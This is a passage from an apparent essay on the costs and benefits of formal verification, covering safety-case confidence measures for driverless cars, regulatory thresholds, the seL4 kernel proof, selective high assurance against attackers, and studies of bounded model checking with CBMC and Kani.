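A company can also restrict what the car does. SACE calls this a reduced operating domain, and gives the example of a shuttle that drives slowly after its long-range sensors fail. This option can change the kind of benefit a proof provides. If a company would obey the collision limits with or without a proof, then without one its cars would drive more slowly rather than hit more people, so the benefit of the proof is the travel time it saves.

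Suppose that 1,000 driverless taxis each cover 35,000 kilometres a year at 50 km/h, on roads where the company can't yet show that 70 km/h is safe. At 70 km/h, each taxi would save 200 hours a year. If an hour is worth $30, the ceiling value is $6 million a year for the fleet. This figure excludes the harm to people whom unproved taxis would hit at 70 km/h, because the company never intended to take that risk.

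A reviewer uses a safety case to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, while an analyst uses the staged estimate to decide which evidence to gather next. These uses overlap somewhat. *Combining Software Evidence*, by Weaver, Despotou and colleagues, says that a structured notation helps developers see which evidence they need and helps reviewers judge whether the whole set is enough. An unsupported goal in a GSN diagram is an obvious candidate for spending, but the diagram doesn't show how much the missing evidence would cost.

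A favourable estimate is not itself evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest weighing evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false. One popular measure, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, is:

[P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)]

Here c is a claim, ¬c is its negation, and e is the evidence. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and evidence that scores zero is useless. If c is the claim that a particular car has the safety property, a favourable estimate scores zero when an analyst would be just as likely to reach it for a car without the property.

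The score could even be negative, because a guarantee tends to be worth most when the unverified system does a lot of harm. If analysts reach favourable estimates for 80% of the systems that lack a property and 40% of those that have it, a favourable estimate scores −0.33. If engineers complete a proof for 60% of the systems that have the property and, because of mistakes in the specification, for 1% of those that lack it, a completed proof scores 0.97.

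### Putting a number on confidence

Safety engineers disagree about whether anyone should calculate confidence in a whole safety case. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, propose a way to do it. They give each claim a confidence between 0 and 1, and treat the remainder as uncertainty rather than as belief that the claim is false. If two pieces of evidence support claim A independently, such as tests (B) and formal verification (C), the confidence in A is:

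g(A) = p × g(B) + q × g(C) − p × q × g(B) × g(C)

Here g means confidence, p is the confidence in A that B alone would give if B were not in doubt, and q is the same for C. In their example, the arbitrary values p = 0.9, q = 0.7, g(B) = 0.8 and g(C) = 0.7 give g(A) = 0.8572.

They then vary each number to find the weak points of the argument. Raising g(B) to 1 increases g(A) to 0.949, while raising g(C) to 1 increases it only to 0.916, so B looks like the better target. But Guiochet and colleagues admit that the method doesn't show which confidence value is easiest to raise. If perfecting the tests cost $2 million and perfecting the formal verification cost $500,000, the formal verification would add about two and a half times as much confidence per dollar.

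They have another formula for claims that need several pieces of support at once, such as a claim that engineers have dealt with every hazard on a list. Each hazard has a weight between 0 and 1, and confidence in the overall claim can't exceed the average weight. Strangely, this means that confidence can fall when engineers list and eliminate another hazard. If the list has one major hazard with a weight of 1, and engineers are certain they have eliminated it, their confidence in the overall claim is 1. If they add a minor hazard with a weight of 0.1 and are just as certain they have eliminated it, their confidence falls to 0.55. They could restore it by deleting the minor hazard. When Guiochet and colleagues applied the method to a rehabilitation robot, all but two of the arguments in their 65-node network were for claims that need several pieces of support at once.

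Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for faults like this in 12 proposed methods. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' examples and showed that every method could produce implausible results. They also knew of little evidence that any method would give trustworthy answers in practice. The inventors usually offered an example with a plausible result, rather than a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The same criticism applies to the staged estimate, since nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure by experiment or against past cases.

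Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to decide whether an argument is sound before they calculate anything. In their framework, Assurance 2.0, each step should be deductive where possible, so if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Engineers also search for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail, and record how they dealt with each one. They should accept the case only when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. The argument about pedestrians would not pass yet, because its assumption about the surroundings has no support.

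Once an argument is sound, reviewers can multiply their confidence in each claim if the claims are independent. Adding up the doubts, as Littlewood and Rushby did for two channels, is more cautious and also works for steps that aren't deductive. Both methods give low confidence for long arguments. With 20 claims at 95% confidence each, multiplying gives 36% and adding the doubts gives 0%. Such figures would be hard to use as a pass mark, and *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the Assurance 2.0 approach, rules out using them for overall decisions. Assessors use them to track weak parts of an argument, compare arguments for different integrity levels, and assess the remaining risks.

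Early in a project, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest entering exaggerated figures, such as 95% for high confidence and 5% for low, and changing them to see which claims matter most. This is close to the staged estimate but leaves out cost. They also advise aiming for about the same high confidence in every claim. That is right if all claims cost the same to improve, but otherwise engineers should spend where they gain the most confidence per dollar.

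Rough cost-benefit estimates seem reasonable for choosing which evidence to collect, as long as reviewers decide separately whether the car is safe enough. An error would then mostly waste money, but it could kill somebody if reviewers used the same estimates to approve the car for the road.

### When a threshold makes information harmful

Regulators sometimes do use a probability as a pass mark. For example, a building code may keep a structure closed to the public if it is too likely to fail. Such a rule undermines the earlier argument that information can't have a negative value, because the argument depends on the decision maker being able to ignore a result she doesn't like. She can't ignore a result that takes her over the regulator's threshold.

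In *Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints*, Pozzi, Malings and Minca describe an owner whose asset is either sound or damaged and certain to fail. Failure would cost her three times as much as a repair, so she would choose to repair the asset only if the probability of failure were above one in three. The regulator requires her to repair it once that probability reaches 10%. She can order an inspection whose reading averages 1 for a sound asset and 2 for a damaged one, with a standard deviation of 1.

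Suppose the repair costs $1 million and failure costs $3 million. If the probability of failure is just under 10%, the owner can do nothing, at an expected cost of $300,000. If she inspects, any reading above 1.5 raises the probability past 10%, and she must pay for the repair. The chance of this is about 35%. There is also a 3% chance that the asset is damaged but gives a low reading, and then fails. Her expected cost is therefore about 0.347 × $1 million + 0.031 × $3 million, or $439,000, which is $139,000 more than if she does nothing, even if the inspection is free.

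If the probability is just over 10%, she already has to repair the asset. The inspection now gives her a good chance of escaping the repair, so she overvalues it:

| Owner's position | Expected cost without inspection | Expected cost with inspection | Value of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 10%, with the rule | $300,000 | $439,000 | −$139,000 |
| Just over 10%, with the rule | $1,000,000 | $439,000 | $561,000 |
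| About 10%, without the rule | $300,000 | $289,000 | $11,000 |

These figures match the results of Pozzi and colleagues, who find that the inspection's value ranges from −14% to 56% of the repair cost.

A 10% threshold makes sense if a failure costs society $10 million. The inspection is then worth about $345,000 to society on either side of the threshold. An owner just below the threshold will refuse it anyway, while an owner just above would pay up to $216,000 more than it is worth. Even an almost uninformative inspection can have this effect, because a tiny change in the probability may move the owner across the threshold. Pozzi and colleagues calculate that the owner might pay up to 35% of the repair cost to get such an inspection or to avoid it.

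Perfect information never makes the owner worse off. With it, she would repair the asset only if it were certain to fail, at an expected cost of $100,000. No inspection could achieve a lower expected cost, so the value of perfect information is still an upper limit on what she should pay for one.

The same problem could affect driverless cars. Suppose a regulator allows a car to drive at 70 km/h only if its estimated chance of a certain kind of collision is at most 1% per encounter. A company with an estimate of 0.9% has a reason to stop testing, while one at 1.1% has a reason to pay for tests even if they would provide little information.

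The choice of pilot can reduce this problem. An inspection hurts the owner in the example only if it can leave the probability of failure between 10% and one in three, where the regulator requires a repair that she wouldn't choose. If the probability starts below 10%, a bounded check that finds either a definite fault or nothing can't leave it in that range, because she will want the repair if the check finds a fault, and the probability falls if it doesn't. A check that would catch half of all damaged assets is worth about $100,000 to her. A company close to a regulatory limit should therefore be more willing to run such a check than another round of road tests, provided that its engineers can confirm that any fault in the model also exists in the car.

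Regulators can also change the owner's incentives. An extra $7 million penalty for failure would raise her cost to $10 million and make her own threshold 10%. A subsidy covering 70% of the repair would also make the threshold 10%. Pozzi and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, combining a penalty of about $4 million with a subsidy of $300,000 would pay for itself. But a penalty has little effect on a company that would go bankrupt before paying it, so a regulator may have to require such companies to do the test.

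## Operating-system kernels and the price of a full proof

Nobody has carried out the proof about pedestrians, so the amount of work it would take is unknown. Engineers have finished a full proof for an operating-system kernel and published how much work it took and what it leaves out.

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Nothing can protect other programs from its mistakes, so a single bug can do almost any kind of damage. A microkernel keeps this part as small as possible and leaves other jobs, such as running device drivers, to ordinary programs. seL4 is a general-purpose microkernel that researchers in Australia designed so that they could prove it correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *seL4* that it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler.

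### What the seL4 proof covers

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a chain of proofs linking four descriptions of a kernel, ordered from most abstract to most detailed. The first is an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel should do, and the second specifies how the kernel does it. The third is the C code, and the fourth is the binary code that the processor runs. For each link, the team proved that the more abstract description allows every behavior of the more detailed one.

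If the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, never gets stuck in an endless loop and always does what its specification requires. The specification could still be wrong, so the team also proved properties that users care about directly, including integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (a program can't read data without permission).

Most of the work went into invariants, which are facts that must be true before and after every request, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. The team proved more than 150 of them. A microkernel is short, but its parts depend heavily on one another, so every operation has to preserve facts about the whole kernel.

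The proof also led to many repairs. It exposed 144 defects in the C code, many of them simple slips that could have crashed the kernel or let in an attacker. Student projects and work on another version of the kernel had already exposed 16 others before the team began proving the code in earnest. The confidentiality proof required hardly any changes to the code, and Klein and colleagues say that, apart from those changes, it made seL4 no more secure. Its value is in the decisions people make because of it, such as running secret and public work on the same machine.

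### What the proof cost

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and general libraries | 9 |
| Specifications and correctness proof | 11.5 |
| Integrity proof | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality proof, including changes to the kernel and earlier proofs | 3.4 |
| Proof linking the C code to the binary | 2 |

The first three items add up to 22.7 person-years and about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of code, at roughly $139,000 a person-year. Klein and colleagues estimate that a team using the same methods and tools could build and prove a similar kernel in eight person-years, for $127 a line. That is twice what a standard cost model predicts for ordinary development without proof.

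The integrity proof was cheap because the team could prove integrity for the abstract specification, and the correctness proof then extended the result to the code. Since several safety properties can share one correctness proof, an analyst who values them one at a time can reject a group that is worth buying. Suppose integrity and confidentiality are worth $2 million each to a company. Integrity alone costs about $2.9 million, including the correctness proof, which is more than it is worth. Confidentiality alone is also too expensive, because it builds on the integrity proof and brings the total to $3.4 million. But that total pays for both properties, which are worth $4 million together, so the company should buy both.

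The effort needed to update a proof after a code change varies widely. Small optimisations that were written in a day took two or three days to prove. A new kind of permission for replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to prove, because it broke many invariants. By 2014, the team was maintaining 480,000 lines of proofs and specifications, roughly 50 for each line of code.

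The proof about the binary covered the whole kernel only at a lower level of compiler optimisation, which typically made the kernel 15–25% slower. Users who want the faster version have to trust the compiler for the parts that the proof doesn't cover.

### What the assumptions take away

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs hold:

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
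|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | The kernel mishandles the switch between programs |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Memory changes by itself, or the processor gives a wrong result |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The kernel reads out-of-date data |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
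| The team identified every condition for safe use of virtual memory | The kernel's own memory accesses go wrong |
| No device misuses direct access to memory | A faulty disk or network driver overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which information can leak (confidentiality only) | A program learns a secret, for example by timing another program |

Some of these assumptions put harms such as hardware failures and timing leaks outside the guarantee, so an analyst should leave those harms out of the ceiling value. She should estimate the chance that each of the other assumptions is false in her system.

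Suppose a manufacturer loses $2 million a year because programs on its devices corrupt or spy on each other. Hardware failures account for $300,000, timing leaks for $200,000, and drivers that have direct access to memory and that the manufacturer doesn't plan to verify for another $500,000. That leaves $1 million that a kernel proof could prevent. If there is a 95% chance that the assembly, start-up and memory-management assumptions all hold, the proof's expected benefit is $950,000 a year, less than half of the original loss.

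The start-up code probably deserves more doubt than its size suggests. Proving the kernel correct exposed about one defect in every 50 lines of C, and at that rate the start-up code's 1,200 lines would contain about 23. But reviewers have checked this code by hand, and it runs only when the machine starts, so the remaining defects should do less harm.

The calculation also treats the proof as worthless if any assumption fails. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, expect a proof to keep some of its value in that case, but they know of no way to measure how much. Murray had worked on the seL4 proofs. He and van Oorschot describe a leak that a colleague discovered within a month of the paper on the confidentiality proof. When seL4 switched between programs, it failed to clear a small piece of processor state, so one program could use it to signal to another. The theorem was still true, because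 the model of the hardware didn't include that state.

Meeting a proof's conditions can also do harm. The confidentiality theorem requires the owner to turn off the seL4 feature that notifies programs when a device needs attention, so drivers have to keep checking their devices. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such restrictions burden the owner even if another assumption is false and the guarantee doesn't apply.

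Some owners of seL4 systems may not have the guarantee at all, because each proof covers a particular processor architecture and configuration (*Which code is verified?*, a forum post). In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick warns that inappropriate claims about seL4 could have serious consequences in real systems.

### When proving part of a program pays

Most commercial software has no such proof. In *Determining an Economic Value of High Assurance for Commodity Software Security*, Gligor, Perrig and Basin (2023) consider this a rational choice. A company compares the cost of preventing a security breach with the expected cost of recovering from one. If a $2.9 million breach has a 10% chance each year, the expected loss is $290,000 a year. A company that paid for the original seL4 work by itself would need almost 11 years to get its money back, even if the proof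 prevented every breach.

They argue that this balance is changing. Breaches now cost nearly 1% of the world's output, a threefold increase in a decade. The average recovery costs $4.24 million, or $2.9 million for companies with the most advanced detection tools. Meanwhile, their figures suggest that proofs have become much cheaper:

| Project | Date given | Cost per line | Lines that $2.9 million buys |
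|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 2013 | $362 | 8,000 |
| Ironclad Apps, a set of secure applications | 2014 | $128 | 22,700 |
| A kernel that separates input and output devices | 2020 | $225 | 12,900 |
| EverCrypt, a cryptographic library | 2020 | $40 | 72,500 |

The fall in cost per line is less clear than Gligor and colleagues think. They acknowledge that the projects differ in complexity, design and the skill of their teams, but consider the trend unmistakable. The seL4 figure includes nine person-years of work on tools, and repeating the work would cost an estimated $127 a line, almost the same as Ironclad Apps. The apparent fall between 2013 and 2014 could therefore just be the difference between a first attempt and a repeat. The figure for the input-output kernel assumes $300,000 a person-year. At seL4's rate of pay, it would be about $104 a line. EverCrypt cost much less, but it is a cryptographic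 library, not a kernel. A company planning to prove a kernel should probably budget more than $100 a line.

Gligor and colleagues propose "selective high assurance", which means isolating a few small security-critical components and proving only those. In their example, a typical US company loses $8.7 million a year to three breaches at $2.9 million each. Proving three components of 72,500 lines each, at $40 a line, also costs $8.7 million. If the proofs stop all three breaches, the company breaks even in one year.

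The component size in this example is the largest that breaks even. At seL4's cost, each component could have only 8,000 lines, slightly fewer than seL4 itself. According to the paper, the few systems with code-level security proofs all have fewer than 50,000 lines, so a component of 72,500 lines would be larger than any of them.

The losses look too high as well. Gligor and colleagues quote annual insurance premiums of under $2,500 for each $1 million of cover, so $8.7 million of cover would cost under $21,750 a year. No insurer would charge so little if it expected to pay out $8.7 million every year. Insurers exclude some breaches, such as those through known flaws that the company failed to fix, so the premium understates the true loss, but probably not by a factor of 400.

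The argument is stronger for a software producer, who pays for a proof once and sells the program to many customers. The producer's customers gain more than the proof costs if:

(1 − ε) × R × m × n + V ≤ R × m × n

R is what breaches cost each customer in a year, m is the number of customers, and n is the number of years they use the program. V is the cost of the proof, and ε (epsilon) is the share of losses that it prevents. The left side is the total cost with the proof and the right side is the cost without it. Rearranging gives:

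ε ≥ V / (R × m × n)

If V and R are both $8.7 million and 1,000 customers use the program for ten years, the proof breaks even by preventing only one ten-thousandth of the losses.

### Attackers who go around the proof

Gligor and colleagues also consider that attackers blocked from one vulnerability may exploit another. From a survey of unfixed vulnerabilities, they roughly estimate that a program has up to 1,994 of them. If the three proved components remove three, attackers can still use the other 1,991. They set ε at 3/1,991, or about 0.15%. At that value, each customer saves $13,100 a year, and a producer with 332 customers could recover the $8.7 million in two years.

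This value of ε makes sense if attackers pick vulnerabilities roughly at random. Attackers who keep looking until they get in will use another vulnerability. Gligor and colleagues describe attackers who still cause three breaches a year after the proof, but then ε is zero and no market is large enough. However, their model counts only one vulnerability per proved component, and a component of 72,500 lines probably has many more. Some attackers will also give up if the remaining routes take too long.

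The size of the market needed depends heavily on the losses as well. The paper assumes elsewhere that a company runs 200 applications, so a single program may account for only a small share of its breaches. The table below shows how many customer-years (customers times years of use) it takes to recover $8.7 million:

| Loss per customer | Yearly loss through this program | Customer-years if all attacks hit proved parts | Customer-years if the proof prevents 0.15% |
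|---|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | $8.7 million | 1 | 664 |
| Spread over 200 programs | $43,500 | 200 | 133,000 |
| Equal to the insurance premium | $21,750 | 400 | 265,000 |
| Equal to the premium and spread over 200 programs | $109 | 80,000 | 53 million |

A program with 20,000 customers and a ten-year life has 200,000 customer-years. At that size, the proof pays for itself in every row if attackers can't bypass it, but only in the first two rows if they can. The market needed to justify the proof is 664 times larger if attackers can bypass it.

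Displacement also weakens the paper's claim that companies need these proofs. Gligor and colleagues argue that neither testing nor the threat of punishment can reduce the probability of a breach to 0.25%, the level at which the expected loss equals the insurance premium. But if the three proofs prevent only 0.15% of losses, the probability of a breach falls only from 100% to 99.85%. Selective proof can reach 0.25% only if attackers have almost no other way in.

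An analyst can include displacement in the ceiling value directly:

Harm prevented = L × (1 − d × h)

L is the yearly loss from attacks that now pass through the component, d is the probability that a blocked attacker gets in another way, and h is the harm of that second attack relative to the first. The proof then prevents L(1 − dh) of harm a year. If L is $2.9 million and d is 0.8, that is $580,000 when the second attack is just as harmful as the first and $1.74 million when it is half as harmful. The result can be negative, because attackers choose the route that suits them, and the second route may do more damage than the one the proof blocked.

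Gligor and colleagues suggest a different way to estimate a proof's value, using SCION, a networking system with proved security properties. They would list the published vulnerabilities in ordinary internet software that SCION counters and add up the average cost of recovering from the resulting breaches. They call the total a lower bound, but that holds only if attackers could not switch to other attacks, so an analyst should treat it as L rather than as the harm prevented.

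Before paying for a proof, a company can estimate d cheaply by hiring security testers, forbidding them to attack the component it wants to verify, and seeing how often they still reach the data. If they always succeed within a day, the proof is unlikely to be worth much until the company closes the other routes.

Displacement matters least when every attacker has to pass through the proved component. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) reports that Amazon announced such a component for its cloud servers in December 2025. It separates the virtual machines of different customers who share a server. According to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*, the component checks every action that involves a customer's virtual machine, while the older, larger software still handles jobs such as scheduling. The proof has more than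 330,000 lines. An attacker trying to get from one customer's virtual machine to another's has to defeat this component or find a false assumption in the proof, for example about the hardware.

The attacker could still steal the second customer's password, and that customer would lose just as much even though Amazon's isolation had not failed. The proof may therefore be worth more to Amazon than to its customers, so an analyst has to decide whose losses to count.

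Accidental failures are simpler because there is no attacker to look for another route when the kernel blocks one, so d is usually close to zero. False assumptions are also less dangerous without an attacker. For example, cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in memory at random, but on some machines an attacker can flip them deliberately by repeatedly reading nearby memory, a method called Rowhammer. The argument about costs still applies, including the advantage of spreading the cost of one proof over many copies of a product.

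Suppose that saboteurs cause the 20 preventable failures a year in the invented warehouse-truck example, and that three in four of them would find another way to do the same damage. The guarantee then prevents only $1.0 million of harm a year and still causes the needless stops. Its ceiling value falls from $11.7 million to $2.7 million, so the company should not pay $5 million for the proof.

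## Memory-safety proofs and how engineers choose properties in practice

Few programs justify a full proof like seL4's, but engineers can prove narrower properties with much less work. A popular choice is memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only memory it has reserved and not yet released. C and C++ leave this to the programmer, and mistakes are common. These mistakes account for up to 70% of the severe vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, according to *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024, CrowdStrike's security software read past the end of a block of memory, causing an outage that affected 8.5 million computers and cost about $10 billion.

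### What a bounded check covers

Bounded model checking searches every execution of a program up to a set length. The tool unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and turns the program into a logical formula, which Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, write in essence as:

Φ(τ) = E(τ) ∧ ¬P(τ)

Here τ (tau) stands for one execution. E(τ) is true if the program could run that way within the bounds and the engineer's assumptions, and P(τ) is true if the execution has the desired property. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". A solver looks for a τ that makes the formula true. If it finds one, that execution is a concrete example of the program breaking the property. If none exists, the property holds for every execution that the bounds and assumptions allow.

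The first function below copies a name into a space for 16 characters. The second, called a harness, sets up the check for CBMC, a bounded model checker for C.

```c
void save_name(const char *data, size_t len) {
    char name[16];
    for (size_t i = 0; i < len; i++)
        name[i] = data[i];
}

void harness(void) {
    size_t len;                       // any number
    __CPROVER_assume(len <= 100);
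    char *data = malloc(len);         // any contents
    __CPROVER_assume(data != NULL);
    save_name(data, len);
}
```

A name of 17 characters makes the function write past the end of its buffer. A tester who tries names of five, ten and 16 characters will see nothing wrong, whereas the checker considers every possible name of up to 100 characters. But the bad write happens on the 17th pass through the loop, so a checker that follows only three passes will miss it. The checker will also miss it if the engineer assumes that names never exceed 16 characters. That assumption is harmless only if the rest of the program rejects longer names.

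CBMC can use an unwinding assertion to check whether a loop might run longer than the bound allows. If the engineer corrects the function to reject long names, the loop never runs more than 16 times. A bound that covers all 16 passes then gives a guarantee for every name up to the assumed length.

### Putting old defects back

Amazon, ARM and other companies check large programs this way one piece at a time. A "unit proof" is a harness for one function and the functions it calls, with simple stand-ins for the rest of the program. Amusuo and colleagues tested how well unit proofs find real defects. They took 89 known memory-safety defects in four operating systems for small devices from a public vulnerability database. One researcher put the defects back, usually by removing the input check that had fixed them. The others wrote proofs for the 73 affected units without knowing what the defects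 were.

They began each proof with every loop bound set to one, and raised a bound only when the check couldn't otherwise reach some of the code. They then reviewed the errors the tool reported. If an error came from an input the rest of the program would never supply, they added an assumption to exclude that input. They checked an assumption against the rest of the program only if it looked doubtful.

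| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Found by the standard method | 66 (74%) |
| Found after raising a bound or adding another file | 8 (9%) |
| Missed because the checker ran out of memory | 10 (11%) |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 (6%) |

The first row is the one to use in an estimate, because somebody found the eight defects in the second row only by revising proofs that had missed a known defect. An engineer looking for unknown defects wouldn't know which proofs to revise. Four of the eight involved copying text into a fixed-size buffer, as in the example above. A single pass through the loop reaches every line of such code, so engineers following the method had no reason to try more passes.

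The proofs also exposed 19 previously unreported defects, 17 of which were out-of-bounds reads or writes. When the paper came out, maintainers had fixed five of them, all rated highly severe, and were still investigating the others. None of the 19 was in FreeRTOS, probably because its own engineers had already verified the same units.

The median proof took 72 minutes to write and covered 185 lines of code, from which Amusuo and colleagues extrapolate to about 1,200 lines in an eight-hour day. At Amazon, a new engineer took a month to verify 1,500 lines, or 75 a day. But that engineer was still learning the job, while the researchers timed only their last 21 proofs, after practising on 52. They also left out the time spent setting up the tools for each operating system. A company starting from nothing should expect a pace closer to Amazon's, at least for the first few months.

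Even so, the new defects took little time to find. At the study's average of 87 minutes per proof, the 73 proofs would take about 106 hours, or less than six hours per new defect. Counting only the five defects that maintainers had fixed, that is about 21 hours per defect.

### From old defects to an estimate of benefit

In *Economics of Software Verification*, Holzmann (2001) asked how to determine what verification adds to conventional testing, and whether anyone can show objectively when its benefits outweigh its cost. A company can start to answer these questions for its own software by repeating the experiment with a few of its past defects.

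Suppose a manufacturer of network routers has 120,000 lines of C. Over the past five years, customers and researchers have reported 40 memory-safety defects, and fixing each one and distributing the fix cost $50,000. That is $400,000 a year, so if the company keeps the software for another three years, a memory-safety guarantee is worth at most $1.2 million. The company puts ten of the old defects back, and its engineers find seven of them. The expected benefit of verifying everything is then about 70% of $1.2 million, or $840,000.

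With only ten defects in the trial, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%, which puts the benefit between $480,000 and $1.08 million. The cost is much less certain. If an engineer costs $700 a day, verifying all the code costs $70,000 at 1,200 lines a day and $1.12 million at 75. The project is worthwhile at 1,200 lines a day even if the proofs find only 40% of the defects, but it loses money at 75 even if they find 90%. The company would learn little of use by putting back another ten defects. It should instead time its engineers on some ordinary functions to see whether they can verify more than 100 lines a day, the pace at which the project breaks even if the 70% is right.

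Engineers can also use the locations of the old defects to decide where to begin. If half of them were in the 10,000 lines that read incoming network data, verifying those lines would cost about $93,000, even at the slow pace, and bring half the benefit, $420,000. Amusuo and colleagues similarly suggest concentrating on especially exposed components.

This kind of trial can mislead because it counts defects that somebody has already found, and those still hidden may also be harder for a bounded check to find. The engineers in the study also knew that every unit had a defect. Amusuo and colleagues admit that this may have made the engineers more persistent, though they point to their fixed stopping rules and the 19 new defects as signs that it didn't matter much. However, code with one known defect may well have others, so a company would probably find new defects at a lower rate in the rest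 of its code.

The number of defects found is also a poor measure of harm prevented when one defect can cost $10 billion. If one of the 89 had caused 90% of the damage, finding 66 would have prevented about 97% of the total with that defect included and 7.5% without it. The company can partly correct for this by reintroducing its most expensive defects first. In *Why Verify Software?*, Regehr notes that people in his field, including himself, like to illustrate their talks with exploding rockets and crashed medical devices. He doubts that the implied claim, that verification could prevent such accidents, stands up to close examination.

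The benefit also depends on Holzmann's comparison with testing. If ordinary tests would have caught five of the router company's seven defects, only two count towards the proofs' benefit, which falls from $840,000 to $240,000. Amusuo and colleagues didn't run other methods on their 89 defects. They cite earlier work in which bounded model checking beat testing on benchmark programs, but those programs lacked some of the difficulties of real software. At NASA, Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues planted errors in the software of a prototype Mars rover and compared three kinds of tool, including model checking, with traditional testing (*Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*). A company could do this on a small scale by also giving the damaged code to its testers.

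Finally, a trial with old defects leaves out benefits unrelated to defects. *Software is infrastructure* gives the example of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, which let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

### What projects check and what they leave out

Kolyakov and colleagues studied how engineers use bounded model checking outside of experiments. They collected 2,005 harnesses and their settings from 24 open-source projects, 12 in C that use CBMC and 12 in Rust that use a similar tool called Kani. The projects include operating systems, cryptographic libraries and a database.

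Both tools have built-in checks for common mistakes. Some run by default and others run only if an engineer switches them on. Engineers can also write properties by hand for a particular program.

| | C projects (CBMC) | Rust projects (Kani) |
|---|---|---|
| Default checks in use | 96.9% | 100% |
| Optional checks in use | 52.8% | 0% |
| Projects with handwritten properties | 83% | 100% |
| Average share of harnesses with handwritten properties, in those projects | 66% | 86% |
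| Projects that check whether a result is correct for its inputs | 50% | 100% |
| Projects that check whether stored data changes correctly | 0% | 8% |

No project had switched off a default check. Only two of the C projects checked for memory leaks, in which a program reserves memory and never releases it, and none checked whether variables with a fixed list of permitted values hold only those values.

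The handwritten properties fall into 12 categories. The most common require a result to lie within a range, to be correct for its inputs, or to have a valid structure. Some protect against specific harms. In one cryptographic library, for example, the output must be unchanged or all zeros if encryption fails, so that a program can't send out half-encrypted data by mistake.

Most of each large project remains unchecked. The projects have between 35 and 12,570 functions, but the checks in any one project reach at most 264, so they reach at most about 2% of the functions in the largest project. The median harness covers 98% of the code it could reach. Every harness in a project can therefore have high coverage even when few of the project's functions have a harness.

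Loop bounds are also low, with a median maximum of two among the harnesses that set them. Only three projects use loop invariants, statements that stay true on every pass through a loop and so allow a proof without a bound. The low bounds are less worrying because every project enables the warning for loops that might exceed them, and only two harnesses triggered it.

Some of the properties are wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues found mistakes in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of these harnesses still passed. One contains the following line:

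```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The engineer meant to combine two bytes and compare the result with a stored value. C does the comparison first, using only the lower byte, and then combines the result with the upper byte. If the upper byte is nonzero, the assertion passes regardless of the stored value. Three other harnesses assign the expected value to a variable instead of checking that the variable already has it.

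Wrong assumptions can be just as damaging. In one of FreeRTOS's own proofs, Amusuo and colleagues found an assumption that fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value, so the check covered less than 11% of the code. Reintroducing an old defect is a good test for both kinds of mistake, because a check that still passes is either wrong or doesn't cover that defect.

### Benefit or convenience

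The difference in how engineers use default and optional checks suggests that convenience strongly influences their choices. If they chose each check by its expected benefit, some projects would presumably have switched on at least one of Kani's optional checks, and someone might have switched off a default check.

A more charitable explanation is that engineers who accept the default checks may be relying on a sensible estimate by the people who build the tools, who presumably make a check the default when it is useful for most programs. Of the 19 new defects in the unit-proof study, 18 involved out-of-bounds memory or a null pointer, which the built-in memory checks look for. This is weaker support than it seems, because the study looked only for memory-safety defects.

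Handwritten properties are better evidence of deliberate choice, since somebody had to think of each one. But an engineer may write the properties that are easiest to state. Specifying a result's permitted range often takes one line, while correctly describing how stored data should change can take many. Kolyakov and colleagues mention difficulty, lack of awareness, and the needs of particular kinds of software as possible reasons why some categories are rare.

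The choice of code to check is just as hard to interpret. In the FreeRTOS kernel, 65% of the harnesses are for a single module, while a microkernel written in Rust has harnesses for 42 of its 52 modules. Kolyakov and colleagues say it is unclear whether such patterns reflect priorities or limited effort. Their data can't show which, because the harnesses record only what engineers checked, not what they considered and rejected. The data also don't show what each check has achieved. None of the harnesses that finished reported a broken property, as one would expect if developers had already fixed whatever the checks found.

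A change in a tool's defaults would be a better test. FreeRTOS uses an older version of CBMC and lacks some checks that newer versions run by default. If a project starts using a check when it upgrades, and neither the program nor its hazards have changed, convenience is the more likely explanation. Researchers could also compare the properties each project verifies with its past defects, as Kolyakov and colleagues propose. If a project's worst failures came from memory leaks but it never checks for them, it is probably not choosing properties by benefit.

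The interviews by Brugger and colleagues cover full deductive proofs rather than bounded checks, but they do record practitioners' reasons for verifying software. Besides the criticality of the software, eight of the 29 practitioners mentioned how many people use it. Both are reasonable signs of a high benefit, and neither requires an estimate in money. Feasibility also affects how engineers state the property. Five practitioners said it is hard to find a specification that is strong enough to be worth proving but still possible to prove. Five said they simplify a problem when a proof fails or runs too slowly. This can mean dropping requirements, which one practitioner called "reducing our expectations".

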